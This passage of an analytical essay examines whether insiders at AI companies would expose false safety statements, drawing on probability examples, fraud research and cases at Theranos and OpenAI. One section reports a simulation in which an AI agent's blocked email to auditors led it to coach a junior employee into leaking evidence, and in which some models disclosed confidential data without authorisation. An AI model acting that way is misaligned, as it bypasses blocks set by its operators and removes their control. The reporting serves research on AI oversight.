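Suppose there is a 30% chance that something like this silences all 20 insiders, and otherwise each reports with probability 10% as before. The chance of silence about a false statement is now 30% plus 70% of 12%, or about 39%. An outsider who hears nothing should put the probability of falsehood at 9% rather than 3%.

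Adding more insiders barely helps if they might all stay silent for the same reason. Even if thousands of people knew the truth, a 30% chance of such shared silence would keep the probability that the company's claim is false above 7%. This is a serious problem for the argument that a big company could never keep a secret, because that argument is based on how many people know and leaves out what they have in common. A few insiders in different positions, such as a contractor without shares or a scientist with a standing job offer from a university, may be more useful to an outsider than another hundred employees on the same terms.

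Shared silence does less damage to the value of a report. There are fewer reports of false statements, but a reported statement is still 75% likely to be false, down from 81%.

### Mistaken reports

Reports lose their value when too many are mistaken. In the earlier case, 20 insiders decide independently, each with a 10% chance of reporting a false statement. If the chance of a mistaken report against a truthful company rises from 5% to 20%, insiders correctly report 176 of the 1,000 statements and mistakenly report 160. A reported statement is then only 52% likely to be false. The chance that an unreported statement is false barely changes, at 4%.

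The chance of a mistaken report rises with the number of people who can report. If each of 20 employees has about a 0.26% chance of mistakenly reporting a true statement as false, the chance of at least one mistaken report is 5%. With 87 employees at the same rate, it is 20%. A law that also protects staff who haven't seen the evidence can therefore lead to more mistaken reports without protecting more informed insiders. Wider protection can still be useful, because people outside the safety team sometimes do see the evidence, but it needs a recipient who can check the reports.

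Rewards could lead some people to make false reports on purpose, adding to those made by honest mistake. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how many succeed. If false tips often lead to fines, companies will expect to be fined whether or not they obey the rules, and will have less reason to obey them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. That should discourage people from inventing claims for money, though it wouldn't prevent honest mistakes.

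Companies often respond to a whistleblower by questioning her motives. Beri and Baker studied whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, and at least a third of them appeared to have a grudge. A grudge is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a report. But because the sample leaves out false and failed reports, it can't show whether people with grudges are wrong more often than others.

The table collects the cases so far. All start with a 20% probability that the statement is false.

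| Assumptions | Chance of a report if the statement is false | Probability of falsehood after silence | Probability of falsehood after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 insiders at 2% each | 33% | 15% | 62% |
| 5 insiders at 10% each | 41% | 13% | 67% |
| 20 insiders at 10% each | 88% | 3% | 81% |
| The same 20, with a 30% chance of shared silence | 61% | 9% | 75% |
| The same 20 deciding independently, with 20% mistaken reports | 88% | 4% | 52% |

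### How many people would know

Developing a large AI model used to take a lot of people. In a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues counted the names in the published credits of three older models.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

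The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out product staff, suppliers and the people who build and maintain data centres. For these past models, the lists still give a rough upper limit on how many people could have known that a statement about a safety test was false, because most people who work on a model never see a particular result. If 1% of the contributors had seen the result, there would have been about 13 informed insiders for Gemini and three for GPT-4. If each insider had a 10% chance of reporting the false statement, the chance of at least one report would be about 75% for Gemini and 27% for GPT-4.

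N also depends on what the company is lying about. Baker and colleagues list who would know about different violations of an international agreement on AI. A secret data centre would involve construction crews, security guards, chip and power suppliers, and finance and procurement staff. A false account of a declared model might involve only the researchers who worked on it and the officials who ordered the deception. Insiders are therefore a better check on secret data centres than on false test scores, but outsiders need their help less with data centres, which they have other ways to find.

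Companies can reduce N by compartmentalising information, so that each employee sees only what their work requires. This reduces N even if the company has a good reason for it, such as protecting model weights from theft. If each person who sees a dangerous result has a 10% chance of reporting it, cutting the group from 20 people to five lowers the chance of a report from 88% to 41%. Baker and colleagues worry that a determined violator would go further and use only a small, carefully vetted group that it keeps under surveillance.

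Dividing the work can also leave nobody fully informed. One employee may know that the model passed a test for dangerous capabilities, while another knows what the company told the regulator in confidence. If neither learns what the other knows, neither can tell that the company lied. If the company makes the statement publicly, the first employee can at least compare it with what she saw. In at least 90% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing. People who know only part of what happened may rarely report, or their cases may not become famous enough to appear in such a sample. Either way, it would be rash to count all of them in N.

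AI may reduce N further. Baker and colleagues expect developers to need fewer human staff as AI systems take over software engineering and research, which would weaken every verification method that relies on people. They think some humans will probably remain as leaders, as overseers and in data centres. But the data-centre technicians who replace broken chips won't know the results of safety tests.

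Suppose 20 engineers and scientists used to run a company's dangerous-capability tests, grade the answers and draft the summary, but AI agents now do most of this work and four people review the output. If each person has a 10% chance of reporting a false summary, the chance that at least one of them does falls from 88% to 34%. When no one reports anything, the probability that the summary is false is now 15%, up from 3%. This can happen even if the company only wanted faster tests.

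Anthropic describes a related worry in its constitution for Claude. Illegitimate attempts to seize power have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, who could stop them by refusing. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. A false safety statement is far less serious than a coup, but it too becomes easier when fewer people have to take part.

### AI systems that report wrongdoing

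If AI agents replace human witnesses, perhaps they could also report violations. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a conference paper on systems of interacting software agents, claims that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle and that their digital environments should allow it. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A company could remove this training, but a human would probably have to do so at some point, and that person could become a whistleblower.

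A simulation gives some idea of what such reporting might look like. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed AI agents in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a false safety result. The company claimed that its new model resisted a known way of breaking safeguards, but an older file recorded the model failing at a tenth of the claimed intensity. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised the matter with the company's leadership, who said they were confident in the result. After the launch, the older file disappeared. Claude tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Claude then gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee and helped her word a question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

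Agents rarely disclosed information to outsiders on their own. Over 20 runs each, Claude Opus 4.7 sent out confidential information without authorisation three times, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking or as real-world rates, because they searched for scenarios that would produce interesting failures. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, similarly told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) that such scenarios can be set up to have a particular outcome. Lynch asked who is accountable when an AI that nobody told to leak coaches a person into leaking.

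Copies of a model with the same training are likely to make similar decisions, so a thousand copies would not amount to a thousand independent insiders. They may all stay silent or all raise the same false alarm. The company also decides whether they can send an email. Anthropic says that Claude often lacks context, may be the target of a deception designed to provoke it, and could repeat an error across many conversations. Partly for such reasons, it asks Claude to be cautious about acting alone and to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue.

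A model's refusal to help write a false summary may be more useful than it sounds, because a human then has to write it. That adds one informed insider, although not a likely whistleblower. For now, outsiders have little reason to count AI systems themselves as informed insiders.

### Why an informed insider may stay silent

The probability p is harder to estimate than N. Legal threats and the fear of losing equity both lower it, as the OpenAI agreements showed, and so does the risk to a person's career. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% of the people Beri and Baker studied and helped those of 17–30%. AI staff may have more to lose than most. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

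Loyalty to colleagues may matter as much as money in deciding whether to report. Social consequences discouraged whistleblowers in at least 47% of Beri and Baker's cases, slightly more than the share in which they could confirm a fear of retaliation. They expect these consequences to be severe in AI because the field is small and tight-knit. A researcher in San Francisco who exposes her team may keep meeting its members at parties and at her next employer.

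An employee may also stay silent because she sincerely believes that doing so reduces risk. Some people join a developer because they think that powerful AI is coming anyway and that this company will handle it more safely than its competitors. If one of them discovers that the company has misreported a test, she may fear that a scandal would only help a more careless rival.

Beri and Baker found that concern about harm to the organisation discouraged only two of their 30 whistleblowers. This is weak evidence about AI companies, because everyone in the sample overcame whatever held them back, and hardly any of them can have thought that their employer was protecting the world from its competitors. That belief is probably more common at AI companies that recruit people by promising to be careful. It is also the kind of belief that colleagues share, so it could silence a whole team at once.

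Past secrets offer little help in estimating p. The physicist David Robert Grimes put the chance that a conspirator leaks at about 1 in 250,000 per unit of time, according to Popular Science's *How Many Co-Conspirators Can You Have Before Your Secret Leaks?* With 20 insiders, the chance of a leak would be about 1 in 12,500 per unit of time, and silence would be almost worthless as evidence. But Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, and he relied on only three secrets, all of which came out. One was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and which was exposed about 25 years after penicillin had become the standard treatment. The other two, a scandal over FBI forensics and the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, each took about six years to emerge. Three exposed secrets can't show how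 many others stayed hidden, or how often employees with legal protection report a false safety claim.

His estimate is 25,000 times lower than the 10% used above. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows how easily someone can choose a p that supports the conclusion they want. Studies of employees in other industries are a better guide than either figure.

AI companies could publish some relevant data. After Anthropic released its whistleblowing policy, AIWI, an organisation that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, wrote that Anthropic would be the first AI company to publish reports on how staff use the internal channel and what happens as a result. Even these would leave p unknown, because an outsider who learns that a company received 12 reports from staff still doesn't know whether 12 or 1,200 other people saw something and said nothing.

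### Whether the recipient can judge the report

A report has to reach someone who can check whether it is true. In its 2024 financial year, the American SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Awards normally follow a successful penalty, so some tips that earned none still had value, but somebody had to sort through all of them. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC had only 30–50 staff for this, or two to three tips per person every working day. An AI office would get far fewer tips, but some of them might take a biologist weeks to check.

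Most protected reports are confidential, so what the public can conclude from silence also depends on the recipient's limits. Suppose outsiders hear about a report only if the authority confirms it, and it confirms half of the true reports and none of the mistaken ones. In the favourable case of 20 insiders who each have a 10% chance of reporting, the insiders still report 88% of false statements, but the public learns about only 44%. Hearing nothing then leaves a 12% probability that a statement is false, instead of 3%, and outsiders can't easily tell whether staff are afraid to report or the regulator is too overworked to confirm their reports.

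The public gains in one respect, because every confirmed report in this example is correct. If the authority passed on every report unchecked, the public would also get the mistaken ones.

The authority needs access as well as technical skill. If it can't demand the company's logs, it may have only the tester's word against that of her managers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes stronger powers. It treats individuals with evidence of dangerous AI activities as a key source of information, and it would allow inspections of suspected sites based on credible information. No authority has such powers over AI developers today, and a company would have good reason to fear that inspectors might see its trade secrets. But inspectors with access to the company's records could check the tester's claim directly,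 without having to guess whether she is reliable.

Insiders are less likely to report problems to an office that ignores reports. In at least 40% of the cases Beri and Baker studied, whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their information.

### Why one document can outweigh a thousand silent employees

The examples above treat a report as an allegation that may be mistaken. A document that an outsider can check is much stronger evidence. Suppose a truthful company has only a 0.5% chance of facing a mistaken report with a test file attached. If there are 20 insiders and each has a 10% chance of reporting a false statement, such a report makes the company's statement 98% likely to be false. If each has a 2% chance, the figure is still 94%. If an official confirms that the file is genuine, concerns the released version of the model and contradicts the published sentence, the statement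 is almost certainly false, regardless of how many other people knew or how likely they were to speak.

A whistleblower's report, or the lack of one, helps an outsider check a developer's statement only if a document could contradict it, as with a published score. A document can rarely contradict a judgement that the remaining risk is "low".

Nobody can check silence in the same way. To treat it as confirmation, an outsider has to know that N and p were both high, that the insiders had no shared reason to keep quiet, and that a report would have become visible. The company influences nearly all of these conditions, because it decides who sees a test result, what employees sign and how much of their pay is in shares. It also usually knows far better than any outsider whether the conditions hold. An outsider who counts silence in the company's favour is therefore still relying largely on the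 company.

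## What other industries show about whistleblowers

Nobody has measured how likely employees of AI companies are to report a false safety statement. Researchers know more about fraud and workplace safety, because lawsuits, complaints and penalties there leave records they can count. These records show roughly how often insiders expose hidden wrongdoing and what harm they suffer for it. They show less clearly how much the law can change the rate of reporting or the harm.

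### How often employees expose fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, investigated who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case. In 64 cases the fraud came out through the company's own governance, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%.

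Employees did better at exposing these frauds than the professionals whose job was to catch them, but more than four in five of the frauds came to light without employees. Dyck and colleagues think few, if any, frauds can happen without several employees knowing. So in most of these cases, some employees probably knew and did not go public before someone else did. The researchers could not rule out that a few secretly tipped off a journalist.

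If 20 employees knew about a typical fraud, a 17% chance of exposure would mean that each had a less than 1% chance of exposing it, far below the 10% in the more reassuring calculations above. This estimate is rough because the 20 is a guess and the sample leaves out frauds that nobody ever discovered, as well as those that companies stopped early after an internal warning.

Insiders can also help after someone else has raised the alarm. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with raising the alarm about Enron. They don't credit Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower, because the scandal was already emerging when her information came out. An employee of an AI developer could help in a similar way if she had logs that explained a suspicious result found by outside testers.

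### What rewards change

In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to financial rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers, and American health companies earn much of their revenue from the government. In three settled cases in the sample, whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

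The researchers tested several other explanations. Employees in regulated industries were not generally more likely to expose fraud, and differences in company hierarchy did not explain the gap. Health care did not have more frivolous lawsuits either. But employees exposed only 27 frauds in the sample, so a few cases could change these percentages a lot.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a better test and a larger sample of over 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the same Act between 1994 and 2012. Three federal appeals court decisions had increased the potential rewards in some parts of the country at different times, so the researchers could compare the courts bound by each decision with the rest. The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and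 the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%.

If bigger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, officials would probably have dismissed more claims early. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to raise the matter inside the company first. The 6.9% is smaller than the gap between 14% and 41%, but it measures the effect of raising an existing reward, whereas most employees outside health care had no such reward.

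In 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority reported that they had found no empirical evidence that American rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. Later results from Dey and colleagues contradict this, at least for fraud against the government. Dey and colleagues also note that the European Union's 2019 directive does not require member states to offer rewards.

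The best-known reward programme belongs to the SEC, which pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips and awards of more than $60 million to 48 people. Two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, after sending over 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

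The report does not include the share of tips that led to action. Dividing 48 by 27,000 would badly understate that share, because an award can come years after the tip and a useful tip may lead to a penalty too small to qualify for one.

The SEC has also become less generous. It paid over $255 million in the 2024 financial year (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year. Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) reports that by August total payments were slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award had fallen to a historic low.

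An employee can give valuable help and still receive no award. In one 2025 case, the SEC credited a whistleblower with substantially advancing an investigation but paid nothing because it had collected no money by the time of its final order.

Rewards based on penalties would probably be modest for AI staff. If California paid a whistleblower 30% of the $1 million maximum penalty under SB 53, she would receive $300,000. That is about six and a half months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer, based on figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. It would make up for a short period without work but not for a lost career.

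### What whistleblowers lose

Where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. This figure is based on only 17 people, but Dey and colleagues found similar results in a much larger sample. Whistleblowers said that employers fired them in over a third of cases, harassed them in about 16% and threatened them in about 10%. They reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases.

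Federal law had forbidden retaliation against these employees since 1986, so a great deal of retaliation happens despite legal protection. But the figures come from the employees' court filings, and employees whose companies listened and fixed the problem had less reason to sue. The same bias affects the filings' accounts of how companies responded to the original concern. In these accounts, most companies ignored it, 10% tried to cover it up, and only 6% opened an internal investigation.

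The long-term losses look smaller. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people of the same gender and a similar age who had held similar positions at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3–8.6% lower, or about $5,500–6,500 a year. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of such losses.

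But the researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood in place of their actual pay. A whistleblower who lost half her salary and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The researchers also looked up the later careers of 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site and found that 52% had moved to an equivalent or better job, but people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile up to date.

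Auditors who expose a client's fraud also risk losing that client. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, half of them did so within about a year, compared with 14–15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out in another way. The company usually ended the relationship. Outside evaluators of AI models could similarly lose access to the models if they expose problems, and the federal bill would not clearly protect that access.

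### Whether protection leads to more reports

Early evidence from Dyck and colleagues is discouraging for supporters of legal protection. The share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13% after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, which protects whistleblowers from retaliation by their employers. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job helps little if colleagues shun the whistleblower, and not at all if the fraud bankrupts the company.

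The fall doesn't mean that protection silenced anyone. The same Act gave auditors new duties and made them more independent of management, and the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. Employees could have exposed as many frauds as before and still had a smaller share. The data also end in 2004, before many people could have learned how the new protection worked in practice.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) measured more directly how much the fear of dismissal matters by studying large increases in state unemployment benefits, which make losing a job hurt less without changing the law on retaliation. After these increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties rose as well, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where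 retaliation was more likely.

*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* estimates, in an undated abstract, that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. If five insiders each have a 10% chance of reporting a false safety statement, raising each chance by that proportion would raise the chance of at least one report from 41% to 52%. That increase would be well worth having, but it would still leave a 48% chance that nobody reports the statement.

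Real laws would probably achieve less, because none of them saves every job. The estimate also depends on how workers respond to unemployment benefits, which would matter little to an engineer with $2 million in unsold shares. A rule that protected her shares might affect her more, but we can't estimate how much from this study.

Penalties seem to matter too. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that statutes against retaliatory firing made workplaces safer only where employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. This supports the complaint that the federal bill's double back pay is too little. A company that expects to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a launch could treat that as a minor expense.

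### Whether the threat of a report makes companies more honest

Deterrence is harder to study because researchers have to measure wrongdoing that didn't happen. Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies that had faced a whistleblower's allegation with companies that hadn't. Misreporting and aggressive tax practices fell significantly at the accused companies and stayed lower for at least two years after the year of the allegation.

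POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* explains that Wilde identified 317 listed companies from retaliation complaints that employees filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2003 and 2010. The sample therefore leaves out whistleblowers who never filed such a complaint. The accused companies may also have improved because lawyers and regulators were watching them, rather than because their managers feared another whistleblower.

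Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, examined whether the threat of whistleblowing deters fraud at companies before anyone has accused them. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's reward programme for whistleblowers. Because the programme covered all listed American companies at almost the same time, they had no obvious group of unaffected companies for comparison.

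Researchers used state laws to study the effect of the federal whistleblower programme. If a state with its own False Claims Act had invested pension money in a company, an employee who reported accounting fraud there could already earn a reward from the state. The federal programme was a bigger change for companies in which no such state had invested. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that these companies' "F-scores", which estimate the likelihood of accounting fraud from financial statements, fell by up to 22%.

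Other research has found similar effects. In an earlier dissertation, Lee found that exposure to the state laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes a separate study of how the federal programme affected companies' accounts.

These are the most encouraging results for the idea that whistleblower laws can improve conduct even if few people report. However, F-scores could have fallen because managers became honest or because they got better at hiding fraud from anyone who reads the accounts. Dodd–Frank also introduced rewards and new protection together, so we can't tell from these results what protection would do alone. SB 53 offers no reward, so its effect on managers could be much weaker.

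Whistleblowing may also lead to harsher punishment. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that when whistleblowers were involved, companies paid higher penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. This may be because employees are more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway. But if insiders supply the evidence that makes a severe penalty possible, counting reports understates how much reason managers have to fear them.

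### Why many internal reports can be a good sign

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies, obtained from a provider of reporting systems. According to a summary by the anti-corruption centre U4, companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and government fines, and to pay less in fines.

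*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) explains that a larger number of reports doesn't necessarily mean a company has more problems. It can mean that managers want to hear about problems and deal with them early. The reporting system may be only part of the reason these companies face fewer lawsuits, since careful managers would probably both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits in other ways.

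Report counts will be hard to interpret when AI companies publish figures on their internal channels, as Anthropic has said it will. Suppose one developer receives 40 reports in a year and another of the same size receives two. The first may have more safety problems, or employees at the second may be too frightened to use the channel. It would help to know how many reports each company confirmed and what it changed as a result. If a company published only the total, and readers treated a high number as a scandal, its managers would have a reason to discourage reports.

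### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. From 2013 it offered tests to patients in Walgreens pharmacies. Its own device, the Edison, could perform only a small number of tests and often gave unreliable results, so the company ran most tests on commercial machines. Outsiders could not examine the Edison, and employees had signed confidentiality agreements.

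In early 2014, Tyler Shultz, an employee at Theranos, learned how the company was checking the accuracy of its tests. Laboratories have to test samples from an outside body and report the results. Theranos tested these samples on commercial machines, even when it ran the same tests for patients on its own device, the Edison. An AI developer would do much the same if it gave regulators the scores of one model and released another. Shultz wrote to New York State's health authorities under a false name, raised his concerns with Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive, and resigned, but Theranos continued to test patients.

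Erika Cheung worked in the company's laboratory, where she saw the Edison repeatedly fail quality checks. She also left in the spring of 2014. Both later spoke to John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, and came under pressure from the company's lawyers. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories, and its inspectors arrived within days.

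The inspectors read the laboratory's records and found that the Edison had often failed the company's quality standards. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that problems at the laboratory posed an immediate danger to patients. In May the company voided all Edison results from 2014 and 2015, and in July the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes for two years from running a laboratory. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

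Theranos voided the results eight months after Cheung's letter, but more than two years after Shultz's first complaint. In the meantime, patients received results they could not trust. The case suggests that someone at an AI company who discovers a false test result could get it corrected with one letter, though the correction may take a worryingly long time.

Cheung's letter worked because the agency could enter the laboratory, demand its records and stop it from operating. The inspectors could also compare the company's results with accepted standards of accuracy. An official who received the AI tester's file might agree that it contradicted the model report, but nobody has set a standard for how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and developers have no licence that a regulator could revoke.

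### Reporting danger without proving a violation

Cheung could point to broken laboratory rules, but some safety laws don't require a worker to show that a rule was broken. The US government's guidance for employers, *Whistleblower protections*, describes a whistleblower as someone who reports workplace conditions they believe to be "unsafe or illegal". In an example from OSHA's *Know Your Rights*, a worker calls OSHA about a fire hazard and tells her employer about the call. A few days later, the employer refuses to let her swap a shift, although it lets everyone else swap theirs. If it refused because of her call, it has broken the law, and she doesn't have to show that the hazard violated a fire regulation.

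Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI, because the worst accidents are rare but could harm many people. According to National Law Review, the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees who report nuclear safety risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts unverified allegations, including claims that a safety measure is inadequate. For example, an engineer who thinks a pump would fail in an earthquake can report it before one happens.

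Like the general laws in Illinois and New York, these show that a whistleblower system can cover dangers as well as crimes. But the Commission has much that an AI regulator would lack. It approves a reactor's design before anyone builds it, keeps inspectors at power plants, and can order a reactor to shut down. When the engineer reports her concern about the pump, the Commission's staff can compare her calculation with the approved design.

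An AI regulator that received a report of a dangerous model would often have no approved design or agreed method of calculation to check the report against. It could still protect the whistleblower and ask independent experts to repeat her tests. But it should expect more disputes that it can't settle, and it would need the power to act before everyone agreed that the danger was real.

### Where AI is harder than fraud

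Fraud investigators look for something that has already happened. Invoices and bank transfers can show that a company lied, and accounting rules define what it should have declared. If an AI employee has logs that contradict a published score, officials can check her report in nearly the same way, so the evidence from fraud cases applies best to reports like hers. It applies poorly to a colleague who believes that a model will become dangerous after two more rounds of training, because officials could investigate his report for a year and still not know whether he was right.

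Late reports are also less useful when the harm is irreversible. The three cases in which Dyck and colleagues recorded large rewards took between five and ten years. A company can still repay stolen money after ten years, but a report about a model that helps people make weapons may achieve nothing if it takes even a few months to produce a response.

Researchers may never be able to study AI whistleblowers in the same way. Berger and Lee could compare large numbers of listed companies, and Dey and colleagues had thousands of lawsuits. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and they differ in many ways. If reports rose at two of them after SB 53 took effect, it would be hard to tell whether the law, a new manager or a more alarming model had caused the increase.

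Counting reports would also miss everyone who stayed silent. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) point out in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* that official data on labour violations are incomplete where workers don't complain. They surveyed shop and restaurant workers to measure violations directly. Independent researchers could likewise survey AI staff anonymously, asking whether they had seen a false safety statement and whether they had reported it. With enough honest answers, outsiders would have their first real estimate of how often silence means that nothing is wrong.

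## What insiders at AI companies have disclosed, and what it showed

No one has yet run such a survey, so most of what outsiders know about whistleblowing at AI companies comes from individual cases, several of which have become public since the 2024 open letter. A case helps to check developers only if outsiders learned something from it that they could confirm and would otherwise have missed, and the most famous case achieved the least by that standard.

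### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo saying that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights and most important research secrets. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports the account he gave in a podcast interview in June 2024. He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and executives, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI suffered a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He says that the board then pressed the executives about security, that the executives were very unhappy with him, and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

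OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had shared a different document, on future safety and security measures, with three outside researchers. OpenAI called this a leak. According to Aschenbrenner, the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027–2028. He says that he had removed anything sensitive, that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments, and that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline. He also says the company told him that it would have warned him about the document instead of firing him if he had not sent the security memo.

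OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said the concerns he raised internally and with the board were not the reason for his dismissal, NDTV reports. Before he gave his account, Woo and Palazzolo of The Information had cited an unnamed person who said OpenAI fired him and a colleague for alleged leaking. The journalists could not establish what either man had leaked.

Both sides agree that he sent the memo and that OpenAI later fired him. They disagree mainly about why it fired him. His account of what OpenAI told him, if true, would be strong evidence of retaliation, but the public has only his word for it. A dismissal letter or a witness to the conversation could settle whether his account is true.

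Outsiders learned more from the case about the security incident than about the dismissal. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, relied on two unnamed people familiar with the incident. They said that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company meeting in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In its reply to the Times, OpenAI disputed the link between the memo and the dismissal but did not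 dispute the breach.

Outsiders could hardly have learned of the breach without insiders. Everyone at the April meeting could have told a journalist, yet the details took about 15 months to come out. The GPT-4 credits list about 300 people. If that many employees knew about the breach and two of them spoke to the Times, fewer than 1% did so in those 15 months. The true share could be higher, because others may have talked to journalists who published nothing. Employees also have less reason to expose an incident that executives have openly explained to them than to expose a lie. Even so, the case suggests that a secret known to hundreds of people won't necessarily get out quickly.

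Aschenbrenner had little legal protection. California's general whistleblower statute probably didn't cover his memo, because weak security was not obviously illegal. The statute also doesn't cover disclosures to outside researchers. The federal bill would cover a memo like his, but not the document he sent to the researchers. A company that wanted to punish an employee for such a memo could therefore still cite the document, and a court would have to decide which one led to the dismissal.

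### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who was its vice-president of product policy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal she had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had announced the plan in October 2025. Landymore notes in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that she had been on leave before she was fired.

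OpenAI still denies any link between her objections and the dismissal, and she calls its stated reason, discrimination against a male colleague, "absolutely false".

Later events supported her view of the product. OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely after employees and investors objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The company's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan. Its age check had also classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so the check would have let in about 12 million if all of them had gone through it.

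An outsider can't tell from that why OpenAI fired her. A company can fire someone for real misconduct even if she was right about a product, and it can invent misconduct to get rid of a critic. It would help to know when the colleague complained. A complaint made before she criticised adult mode would support OpenAI's account, while an investigation that began the week after her criticism would support hers.

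She disagreed with OpenAI about whether the product was safe enough to launch, which is a matter of judgement. The 12% figure is a reported fact that a regulator could ask OpenAI to confirm. If OpenAI had launched adult mode and promised parents that its age check kept children out, any employee with that figure could have shown that the promise was misleading. To be protected, that employee would have needed to point to a consumer protection law that the promise broke.

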